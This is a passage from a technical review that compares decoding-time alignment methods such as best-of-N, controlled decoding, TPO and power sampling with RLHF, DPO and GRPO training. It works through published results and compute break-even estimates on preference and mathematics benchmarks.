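The same method covers an attacker who asks repeatedly and uses the worst reply. The suitable function in that case is $-e^{-10u}$, which penalizes the lowest-ranked answers most. Compared with the best existing methods, InfAlign raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries, and the worst-of-N win rate for harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger model judged the outputs and agreed with human preferences in about 77% of cases, so the smaller gains deserve some caution. Balashankar and colleagues also ran their training without any selection step and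 compared it with best-of-N. On the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, their method and GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, performed similarly and came close to best-of-N, which is direct evidence that training can get near the distribution that selection produces.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the idea to ordinary fine-tuning and to majority voting. Suppose a checker can recognise a correct answer and the model gives one with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, and its slope shows where further training would help. For fine-tuning, each example's update has to be multiplied by

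$$w = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For $N = 64$, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a weight of 0.72. A problem it solves half the time has a weight of almost zero, because at least one of 64 attempts is almost certain to succeed already. Standard training would keep updating the model on both.

Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Training for 64 attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries from 59.8% to 67.6%, but accuracy on a single try fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the gain is fairly clear but the loss is less certain. The improvements with majority voting were around 2 points and could be due to chance. If the loss is real, developers have to decide before training whether they will select among several outputs, since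 a model trained for 64 attempts does worse in a product that makes only one.

### Cost, and the missing chain of thought

Even when both methods aim at the same distribution, which one uses less compute again depends on how many queries the trained model answers. Best-of-16 generates fifteen more answers per query than a distilled model, but the distilled model must first be trained. None of the theorems includes the number of queries. Huang and colleagues, and Sriraman and Block, count only the samples drawn for one prompt, with the model and the reward model already in place.

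A shared target also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to find the one that ends at a given goal. Pretraining teaches the model a bad shortcut, which is to choose a first step at random and follow that path to its end. With $d$ paths, this is right $1/d$ of the time. Guidance by a learned value, whether from $Q\sharp$ or from Controlled Decoding, corrected the shortcut almost completely. With REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the weights, accuracy stayed at $1/d$ or below. The task is artificial and designed to expose this weakness, but on it a frozen model with a good scorer succeeded where updating the weights failed.

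The larger gap is that the theorems about best-of-N do not cover how reasoning models work. They assume independent draws from a fixed model and a score for each draw. In a chain of thought, the model can use the mistakes in its first attempt when it makes a second, and there is no outside score. Sriraman and Block distinguish this serial use of computation from the parallel use that they analyse. Balashankar and colleagues list chain-of-thought reasoning among the procedures used at answer time, but they work out transformations only for best-of-N and worst-of-N.

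One could still apply the tilted distribution to a reasoning model by treating the chain and the answer as one text. The chain is then a prefix, with the value that Zhou and colleagues give any unfinished text. If the reward depends only on the answer, the optimum favours chains in proportion to how well the base model's answers tend to turn out after them. A long chain containing a correction would gain probability if such chains already led to better answers than short ones in the base model. This optimum is where training should end up, given unlimited optimisation and a correct reward. It does not predict how many reasoning tokens an answer needs, or whether a 5,000-token chain does better than using a reward model to pick the best of sixteen short answers.

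## Preference experiments: decoding methods against RLHF and DPO, with the compute counted

Several research groups have compared a frozen model plus a reward model with the same model trained by RLHF or DPO. The frozen model has often done as well or better, but it has usually used far more computation per answer. Whether the trained model does better depends on what the experimenter holds equal.

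### What to hold equal

One option is to adjust each method until its outputs have the same KL divergence from the base model, then compare rewards or win rates. This makes sense if the main worry is drift, since a model that has moved far from the base model may have lost abilities or learned to exploit the reward model. But it ignores compute. By the usual bound, best-of-50 has a divergence of at most 2.9 nats. Picking the best of 6 candidates for each of three successive blocks of text has the same bound but generates about an eighth as many tokens, and a trained model at the same divergence generates only one answer.

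Another option is to give both sides the same computation per query, so that the trained model can also use methods such as best-of-N. This can still put training at a disadvantage, because RLHF and DPO, unlike InfAlign, do not prepare a model for selection among its samples. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that training directly for a large N would need about as many samples per training prompt as the finished system draws per query, which is often impractical.

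The last option is to count everything, with the cost of training spread over all the queries that the model will ever answer. If training costs $C$, a guided answer costs $c_g$ and a plain answer from the trained model costs $c_p$, then the two totals are equal at

$$Q^* = \frac{C}{c_g - c_p}$$

queries. Below $Q^*$ guidance is cheaper, and above it training is. *HyperAlign* (2026), a paper on image generators, does this sum in hours. Its authors trained a small network for 8 GPU-hours, after which 1,000 images took 0.83 hours. FreeDoM, a method that steers each image as the model generates it, took 66 hours for the same 1,000 prompts. On those figures the training paid for itself after about 120 images.

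### Two early tests

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS, their token-by-token decoding method, with two training methods on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on data from Stanford Human Preferences, a large public set of paired replies, and trained a reward model of 350 million parameters. That reward model guided ARGS and supplied the reward for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. They trained another copy of the model with DPO. The average rewards were 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO.

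All three cases used the same base model, but they differed in KL divergence and compute. ARGS scored ten candidate tokens at every step, which made generation take 1.9 times as long when measured on a slightly larger OPT model. The trained models used compute for training instead, and nobody totaled the compute for either approach.

A bigger problem is that the reward model that steered ARGS also produced the scores, so ARGS was directly searching for answers that would score well. Even so, its lead over PPO was only 0.10, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52.5% of the time. The DPO baseline also looks weak. Its diversity score of 0.096, against 0.322 for ARGS, implies that on average more than half of its two- to four-token sequences were repeats.

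Khanov and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a second judge, and ARGS won or tied against PPO in 72.33% of cases. PPO therefore won 27.67%, but the figure doesn't separate ARGS's wins from ties. In a later test with an independent judge, *DIFFPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) ran ARGS on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared each answer to one of its own. ARGS scored below the base model on all four, while DPO scored above it on all four. That is a poor result for ARGS, even allowing that Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned ARGS carefully.

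Mudgal and colleagues made a more careful comparison by plotting reward against KL divergence for each method, using the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model. They varied the penalty strength in PPO, DPO and IPO (a relative of DPO), the strength of the prefix scorer in Controlled Decoding, and the number of samples in best-of-K. Two of their choices, if anything, favored training over decoding. They let DPO and IPO train on fresh samples from the model, which makes these baselines stronger than the usual versions. For the methods that select whole answers or blocks, they used the upper bound on divergence, so those methods may have drifted less from the base model than the curves show.

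The first experiment used the length of the reply as the reward. Length can be measured without error, though it isn't a realistic goal for a chatbot. Blockwise Controlled Decoding and best-of-K gave the best trade-off between length and divergence, ahead of all the trained models.

The results were less clear with a learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. Guidance one token at a time improved little on the trained baselines. Blockwise guidance beat PPO and IPO by a wide margin but fell short of best-of-K. On summaries, it also beat IPO but not best-of-K. One likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate than the original reward model, which was right on 71% of held-out preference pairs, compared with about 63% for the scorers. The judge in these experiments was the largest PaLM 2 model, which was separate from the reward model but from the same family.

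At least on these tasks, then, training does worse than selection at equal divergence, as the theory of best-of-N would suggest. Mudgal and colleagues also compared methods at equal computation per query. They let the DPO model draw 4, 8 or 16 answers and keep the best, and gave the blockwise method the same number of parallel samples. On length, the blockwise method did better at every sample count, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On helpfulness and harmlessness, they added selection to a DPO model, and blockwise guidance did about as well as best-of-4.

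Both sides of that second comparison used a trained model, and in another experiment, combining training with decoding worked best. At a divergence of about 5 nats, a DPO model using blockwise selection needed 8 samples to match what the model without DPO achieved with 32. Training had already accounted for half of that divergence, with no extra compute per query. Mudgal and colleagues also warn that they saw alignment techniques behave inconsistently on safety.

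### Test-Time Preference Optimization

The most informative test at a larger scale comes from Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*. Their method, TPO, joins external selection to self-critique, and works in a loop:

1. The model samples five answers and a reward model scores them.
2. The software picks out the highest- and lowest-scoring answers so far.
3. The model compares the two in words, explaining why one beat the other.
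4. The model turns this critique into instructions for improvement.
5. The model writes five new answers following the instructions, the reward model scores them, and the software adds them to the pool.

After two rounds of revision, the user gets the highest-scoring of the fifteen answers. In one example, a user asks for the best universities for studying robotics. The worst answer, with a reward of −6.5, mentions only MIT, and the best, with −0.3, lists five universities with reasons. The critique praises the longer list, and the instructions are to add more detail on topics such as job placement and industry partnerships.

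Comparing the best answer with the worst seems to matter. When Li and colleagues revised the best answer without using a rejected one, the gains were smaller from the second round on. Revision was also more efficient than plain sampling. With GPT-4 as judge, TPO's fifteen samples beat best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and best-of-60 in 57.5%, although these sample counts exclude the tokens TPO uses for critiques and instructions.

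The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers but no preference training. Li and colleagues compared it with two preference-trained models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and one they made themselves by applying DPO to the same SFT model. The DPO model is the better comparison because its training pairs came from the same reward model that guided TPO.

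| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | HH-RLHF reward | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | −4.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| SFT with DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | −2.8 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| SFT with TPO | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | −0.6 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | −0.5 | 88.7 | 66.4 |
| Instruct with TPO | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 1.3 | 89.6 | 71.6 |

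AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's answers beat those of a version of GPT-4. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful. The HH-RLHF column gives the average reward on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the last column gives accuracy on competition mathematics.

TPO beats DPO in every column. It leads by 17 points on raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, but by only 0.7 points after the standard correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. Most of that advantage therefore came with longer answers, and the Arena-Hard scores, which have no such correction here, may be inflated in the same way. Length bias can't explain the gain of nearly 8 points over DPO in mathematics, because those answers are graded on correctness.

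The evidence on safety is thin. On HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, the reward model that scored TPO's answers had also chosen them. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different reward model choosing the answers, the original one gave even higher scores (0.1 on HH-RLHF, and −4.1 on BeaverTails against −6.7 for the DPO model). This makes it less likely that TPO merely exploited the quirks of one reward model, though two reward models trained on preference data may well share some mistakes. On XSTest, where an independent safety classifier called WildGuard scored the answers, TPO led DPO by 0.6 points, or about three of the test's 450 prompts.

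The last row of the table allows a rough comparison at equal computation per query, because TPO ran with the same settings on the SFT model and on Instruct. Instruct, which had Meta's training, still scored 6 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and almost 2 points of reward higher on HH-RLHF. On Arena-Hard, XSTest and mathematics, the two models were within a point of each other. Instruct differs from the SFT model in more than preference training, so the comparison does not isolate that training's effect. But it suggests that TPO made up for what training would have added on some tasks but not on others.

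The method also needs a capable model. When Li and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward fell over successive rounds. They conclude that a model must follow instructions well enough to interpret a critique and act on it, and suggest that training small models to do this might help. By contrast, a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 45.7 to 53.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds.

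### The break-even

Li and colleagues also estimated the computation in PFLOPs ($10^{15}$ arithmetic operations each). Training the 70B model with DPO on 64,000 examples took about 72,840 PFLOPs, and TPO takes about 9.3 per query. They describe the second number as less than 0.01% of the first (it is nearer 0.013%) and conclude that TPO gives strong alignment with a fraction of the computation.

But one number is the cost of a whole training run and the other is the cost of answering one question. Dividing them gives

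$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800$$

so after about 7,800 queries TPO has used as much computation as the DPO run, and from then on training is cheaper. A research group that evaluates its method on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2 never gets that far. A product that receives a million queries a day gets there in about eleven minutes, and after a million queries TPO has used well over a hundred times as much computation as the training did.

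The figure is approximate, and several factors affect it. One is that the trained model also uses compute to answer. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70B model that fills the 4,096-token context assumed for TPO uses about 0.6 PFLOPs. Subtracting this from 9.3 PFLOPs raises the break-even to about 8,300.

A bigger correction comes from counting the compute used to make the training data. For the DPO run, the model generated five answers to each prompt, 320,000 in all, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each five. The 72,840 PFLOPs cover only training on the finished pairs. If the answers averaged 500 tokens, generating them took about 22,000 more PFLOPs, which moves the break-even to about 11,000 queries. If they all ran to the 2,048-token limit that Li and colleagues assumed for training, generation took more compute than training, and the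 break-even is close to 19,000 queries. The compute used to build the reward model doesn't affect the break-even, since both methods need it.

Reducing the compute used for guidance also helps. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) first draws a few samples for each prompt to estimate the spread of its rewards, then gives most of the remaining budget to the prompts where more samples are likely to raise the reward. Across 12 pairings of language model and reward model, it was competitive with uniform best-of-N given a 20% larger budget. A saving of that size on TPO would raise the simple estimate of 8,300 to about 10,000.

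More ambitious guidance pushes the other way. TPO with the settings in the table does not beat Instruct on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. To beat it on every benchmark, Li and colleagues needed five rounds with 20 samples each, which makes 120 answers instead of 15. If the cost grows in proportion, that is about 74 PFLOPs per query, and the DPO run would pay for itself after only 1,000 queries or so. (Meta has not published enough about its training to put a cost on Instruct.)

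None of this changes the order of magnitude, but how often the preferences change can. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, each with its own rules for how the model should answer, and each customer sends 5,000 queries before the rules are revised. Separate DPO runs for every customer would take about 73 million PFLOPs in total, while TPO would take about 44 million in extra computation. At 20,000 queries per customer, TPO would take more than twice as much computation as training. So the argument that guidance avoids retraining is sound when there are many sets of preferences with a few thousand queries each, but weak when millions of users share one set.

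Guided decoding can also require training. In *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a small "doctor" model steers a large frozen "patient" model. To find out which tokens matter, the researchers prompt the patient once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and measure how much the probability of each token in a human-rated answer changes. They then train the doctor on these signals. They report better results than DPO, and the method saves training compute because the doctor is smaller than the patient. But the doctor has to be trained on each kind of preference before it can steer, and it has to run alongside the patient for every answer.

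Faria and Smith matched compute per query more strictly than any of the studies above. They ran QAlign on an 8B model before preference training and compared it with the DPO version of the same model, given the same number of operations per query to sample many answers and take a majority vote. QAlign made fewer errors on average over five benchmarks. The comparison leaves out DPO's training, about $1.75 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Here that omission favours DPO, because when both methods use the same compute per query, training only adds to DPO's total and is worthwhile only if it improves the answers.

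That result counts against the view that training always works better in the end, but it depends on the trained model also running the compute-heavy procedure. A developer with a DPO model could instead return one answer per query. Training takes about as much compute as generating 1.1 billion tokens with a model of this size. If QAlign uses 50,000 extra tokens per query, a DPO model that answers once uses less total compute after about 22,000 queries, though it is less accurate. Checking answers on the five benchmarks doesn't require a reward model, which avoids the problem of the judge, but the benchmarks are weak tests of preference or safety.

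### Getting more out of a trained model

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, start from a model that already has DPO training. Their argument is that even a perfectly trained model keeps some of the habits of the model it came from, because RLHF and DPO both penalise moving away from it. To remove those habits, they run both models and choose the token whose probability training raised the most:

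$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}_\alpha} \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The set $\mathcal{V}_\alpha$ keeps the text fluent by including only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token under the DPO model. Suppose the SFT model gives one token a probability of 0.60 and another 0.20, and after DPO these are 0.55 and 0.30. Ordinary decoding still picks the first token, but alignment-aware decoding picks the second because DPO made it 1.5 times as likely and made the first slightly less likely.

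Alignment-aware decoding runs two models for each token, so it uses about as much compute as best-of-2. Berdoz and colleagues used best-of-2 on the DPO model as an equal-compute baseline. Alignment-aware decoding won on all six preference datasets in the main experiment, with models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The judge in these experiments was set up more carefully than most. The DPO models and the reward model for best-of-2 were trained on only a tenth of the preference data. The judge was a separate reward model, trained on the full set for four of the datasets and obtained from outside for the other two. In one test, best-of-N selected with the judge itself, which should have given it an unfair advantage. It needed four samples, at about twice the computation, to catch up on one dataset, and was still behind with 50 samples on two others.

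In 502 pairwise judgements by 40 human raters, on answers from a 3B model, alignment-aware decoding won 73.5% of the time against best-of-2 and 58.7% against the plain DPO model. If the judgements were spread evenly over the four baselines, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 58.7% result is only moderately secure. Oddly, best-of-2 did worse than a single answer from the same model. The single answer was generated by taking the most likely token at each step, while best-of-2 chose between two randomly sampled answers, which may both have been worse. Best-of-2 was a fair baseline in that it used the same amount of compute as alignment-aware decoding, but it was perhaps not a very strong one.

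The most telling result on absorption is that alignment-aware decoding helped less when the training improved. In the main experiment, DPO used LoRA, a low-resource method that trains only small add-on matrices. When Berdoz and colleagues let DPO update all the weights of a 3B model, the gain over ordinary decoding shrank from 1.53 points of reward to 0.55 on one dataset and from 3.16 to 1.61 on another. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the win rate against the plain DPO model fell from 61% to 54%. They attribute this to fuller training taking in more of the preference signal, which leaves less for the decoder to recover. Alignment-aware decoding still had a clear advantage on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had also updated all the weights. GPT-4 preferred it to ordinary decoding in 71.5% of cases at 7B and 75.2% at 13B. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO.

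Training can also build the gain from decoding into the model afterwards. Berdoz and colleagues used their decoder to write preferred answers, paired them with ordinary samples from the DPO model, and ran DPO again. The retrained model came close to one trained on all of the original preference data, though it had seen only a tenth of it. A second round made results worse on both of the further datasets they tried.

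### When the helper writes the answer

In DiffPO, Chen and colleagues' own method, a frozen model writes a complete answer and a second model rewrites it. They collected six answers to each prompt, ranked them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained the rewriter to turn the weaker answers into the best one. The rewriter revises up to 256 tokens in parallel. It can serve any number of base models, including ones available only through an API.

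The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does without the frozen reference model.

| | Llama-3 8B, SFT | Llama-3 8B, Instruct | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.09 | 36.83 | 20.15 | 32.81 |
| ARGS | 9.06 | 31.83 | 11.07 | 26.60 |
| Best-of-4 | 35.14 | 45.10 | 33.36 | 34.75 |
| DPO | 29.84 | 47.20 | 31.28 | 35.60 |
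| SimPO | 32.27 | 52.57 | 31.16 | 35.78 |
| DiffPO, 8B rewriter | 36.24 | 36.44 | 34.42 | 35.92 |
| DiffPO, 9B rewriter | 49.72 | 55.84 | 48.99 | 56.22 |

With the 9B rewriter, DiffPO beats both training methods on all four models. But that rewriter started as Gemma 2 9B, a different instruction-tuned model from Google, and its output scores much the same whichever model's answers it rewrites. Rewriting the answers of a 1B Llama model raised the win rate from 15.57% to 50.70%, and rewriting those of GPT-4o raised it from 53.64% to 58.91%. The 1B model's rewritten answers score within about three points of GPT-4o's unaided ones, so the rewriter is supplying most of the answer itself.

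DiffPO's 8B rewriter started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It raises the Llama SFT model's score from 22.09% to 36.24%, well above DPO, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 36.83% without any rewriting. When Instruct is the base model, the rewriter barely changes the score, while DPO raises it by ten points. A 2B rewriter lowered a 14B Qwen model's score from 51.60% to 43.70%. DiffPO may therefore be a convenient way to give one model the benefit of another's training, but these results do not show that correcting answers after they are generated is better than training on the same preferences.

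The best-of-4 row is a cleaner comparison, since the same model writes the answers and GPT-4 judges them instead of ArmoRM. Best-of-4 beats DPO on both SFT models and loses on both Instruct models, each time by less than six points. It generates four times as much text, so at equal total compute DPO has the better case for any widely used model. ArmoRM judged the answers to the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, but it had also ranked the rewriter's training data and picked the best of the four answers, so those scores add little evidence. DPO lowered the harmlessness score of the Llama SFT model from 0.91 to 0.89, and best-of-4 raised it to 0.92.

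### Scale

The largest model on which any of these experiments compared guidance with preference training has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Chen and colleagues rewrote GPT-4o's answers, but they had no version of GPT-4o trained on the same preferences for comparison. No one seems to have published a matched comparison at frontier scale using any of the three ways of counting compute. None of these experiments compares guidance with a model trained to reason, either.

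The result of a test on frontier models is hard to predict. TPO failed on the 8B Llama and worked at 70B, so methods that rely on the model's own critiques may improve as models do. But alignment-aware decoding gained less as the training got more thorough, and the leading developers train far more thoroughly than a university can. The compute comparison is easier to predict. The compute needed for training and for answering grows in roughly the same proportion as models get larger, so the break-even point should stay in the thousands or tens of thousands of queries unless the training data grow too. Even with a hundred times as many preference pairs, it would be under two million queries.

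## Mathematics experiments: explicit search and sampling against learned reasoning

Experiments in mathematics come closer to the comparison that the preference experiments lack. Researchers have tested search and sampling against models trained to reason, and have counted compute more carefully, but only some of their results apply to alignment.

### Search against a larger model

Shortly before o1 appeared, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* whether extra computation at answer time can make up for a smaller model. They tested a version of PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions.

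Their first method was search with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. To train it, they ran several completions from every step and recorded how many reached the right answer, so a step's score estimates the chance of success from there, much like the prefix values in Controlled Decoding. One version of their beam search samples N first steps, keeps the best quarter, samples four next steps from each one kept, and repeats until the solutions are complete. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few samples, but often did worse with larger budgets of up to 256 samples. A version that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worse than the other methods for the same compute. Some of the solutions that search found were only one or two steps long, and others ended in empty repetition, which suggests that search over-optimised the reward.

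Snell and colleagues also sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model got them right in 2,048 attempts. More beam search lowered accuracy on the two easiest groups. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, and nothing helped much on the hardest.

For their second method, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model to revise its own drafts, using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The fine-tuned model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a majority vote still had to choose among the drafts. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and independent samples worked best on hard ones. By choosing the best strategy for each level of difficulty, they could match best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples. As they acknowledge, that comparison doesn't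 count the 2,048 samples per question they used to judge difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget.

The comparison with a larger model depends on how much people will use it. Suppose the larger model has $M$ times as many parameters and trains on the same $D_p$ tokens, and each model has to generate $D_i$ tokens of ordinary answers over its lifetime. Each token takes about three times as much computation in pretraining as in generation. For equal totals, the small model can then multiply its computation per answer by

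$$k = M + 3\,(M-1)\,\frac{D_p}{D_i}$$

Snell and colleagues took $M \approx 14$ and tried three values of $D_i/D_p$: 0.16, 0.79 and 22. These give the small model about 258, 63 and 16 times its usual computation. With light use (low $D_i/D_p$), search and revision beat the larger model on easy and medium questions. With heavy use, or on hard questions, the larger model usually did better. The same reasoning applies to the break-even between guidance and DPO, where each extra query also favours the method that does more of its computation in advance.

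The larger model gave a single answer with no extra reasoning, so this tested search against pretraining. Later work compared search with reasoning models directly. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with well-chosen search beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and the best search strategy depended on the generating model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the question. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) ran the well-known strategies on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating over 30 billion tokens, and found that none was consistently best.

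### Errors in the scorer

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a more serious problem with hard questions. They compared plain repeated sampling with beam search guided by a learned value model, the verifier, on two 7B models. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. With one finished solution per problem, guided search led by 7 to 23 points, depending on the difficulty level. With 32, it trailed at every level, by 3 points on the easiest and 24 on the hardest. When the hardest level was missing from the training data, the deficit there grew to 33 points. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier at some step discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer.

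Coverage overstates the benefit of repeated sampling because it assumes that someone can pick out the right solution at the end. On the other hand, Yu and colleagues matched the methods by the number of finished solutions, and their search drew eight candidates per surviving path at each step, so it used roughly eight times as many tokens. Snell and colleagues found that search helped on fairly hard questions, but for both methods they scored only the answer that the reward model chose. A verifier that discards good paths puts search at less of a disadvantage when repeated sampling also relies on a verifier.

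Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, examined which wrong answers best-of-N selects. Best-of-32 was less accurate than a majority vote over the same samples on questions the model usually answers correctly, but more accurate on difficult ones. Most of the highest-scoring wrong answers appeared fewer than five times in the pool. The reward model probably scored them too highly because they looked unlike the pairs it was trained on. The theory of best-of-N predicts this failure for large pools.

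Their remedy, CRISP, groups solutions by final answer and adds up the scores in each group, so one high score counts for less. It stops early if all the solutions agree. Otherwise it takes opening steps from the best solutions and samples new endings. With Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP solved 67% of the MATH problems, against 62% for the best competing method that used a reward model.

### Verification against imitation

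A developer can also teach a model to use a long token budget by fine-tuning it on someone else's long solutions. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that, under certain conditions, this is worse than learning from scores for the model's own attempts. Their reward stays at 0 until the solution is correct, then gives 1 point for every token left in the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution that becomes correct at token 300 receives 700 points.

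The theorem requires that the base model's correct solutions to the same problem vary widely in token length (heterogeneity) and that a fair share of its samples do clearly better than its average (anti-concentration). With a budget of $H$ tokens and $n$ training examples, imitation can then fall short of a good expert by on the order of $H/\sqrt{n}$, while a method with a verifier falls short by at most about $H/n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the shortfall grows as $\sqrt{H}$ for imitation and stays constant for the method with a verifier.

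Ignoring constants, the two shortfalls are 32 and 1 for $H = n = 1{,}024$, and 64 and 1 for 4,096. But the maximum reward is about $H$, so the gap falls from 3% to 1.6% of the maximum. Intuitively, an imitator is trained on both short and rambling solutions without any signal of which are better, so it learns to produce the mixture. The imitation result is a worst case that holds for some expert in a family of similar ones.

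On MATH, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on chains that joined wrong attempts to a right one. Best-of-N with a trained verifier reached the same accuracy as these models with about an eighth of the tokens, but the fine-tuned models did better on problems with low heterogeneity.

The experiments also included s1, an open reasoning model trained to imitate the reasoning traces of a Google model. Its chain of thought can be shortened or extended to fit a budget. The competing method, best-of-N, sampled many short answers (512 tokens for MATH-500 and 1,024 for AIME) and used a verifier to choose one. Best-of-N was more accurate at the same number of output tokens, although this count excludes the verifier's computation.

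Imitation lost in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, so the results do not show that search beats learned reasoning. Their theorem puts best-of-N on the winning side together with reinforcement learning with checked answers, which was used to train DeepSeek-R1. They state that they do not study the difference between training a model to search and wrapping a search around it.

### A base model sampled differently

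Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did without the verifier as well as the training. They sample from the base model's distribution $p$ raised to a power, which makes likely texts much likelier:

$$p(y)^{\alpha} = p(y)\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log p(y)}$$

This is the tilted distribution with the model's own log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$. Karan and Du use $\alpha = 4$, so $\beta = 1/3$.

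Sampling at low temperature, a standard setting that sharpens each token's probabilities separately, gives a different distribution from the power distribution. Suppose opening A has one continuation, with a total probability of 0.4, and opening B has three, with 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A is more likely. Low-temperature sampling instead squares each opening's total probability, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so B is more likely. The power distribution favours openings with a few very probable endings, and Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a plausible first step can have no good continuation.

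Computing the power distribution exactly is infeasible, so the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, as QAlign does. It generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing likelihoods. After ten attempts, it adds the next block. The table compares the percentage of problems solved with one final answer by this method and by GRPO training on the MATH training problems.

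| | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

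On mathematics, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, and it does better than GRPO on programming, which GRPO was not trained on. The Phi results make power sampling look better than it is because the GRPO baseline is weak. Training Phi with GRPO added 0.6 points in mathematics and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Sampling at low temperature, which needs no extra compute, also accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics.

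Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Karan and Du compare this with one pass of GRPO over the same number of problems, which takes a similar amount of generation if the model tries each problem eight times. But training happens once, while power sampling repeats the extra generation for every query. One pass over the 7,500 MATH training problems with 16 attempts each takes 120,000 generations, and power sampling adds the equivalent of that many after about 15,000 queries. Gradient updates and further passes would raise the number of queries needed to match training several times, but it would still be small for a popular product. The overhead also grows in proportion to the length of the answer. With the same settings, an answer of 6,500 tokens would need about 85 times the usual computation.

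The method also stops working on long answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on newer models and compared it with stronger reinforcement learning. On MATH-500 it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training, partly because their ordinary sampling already used a low temperature. On AIME problems it gave no consistent improvement. For their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and repetitive endings became about twice as common. The near-match with GRPO therefore seems to hold for easier problems and modest training.

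### What reinforcement learning adds

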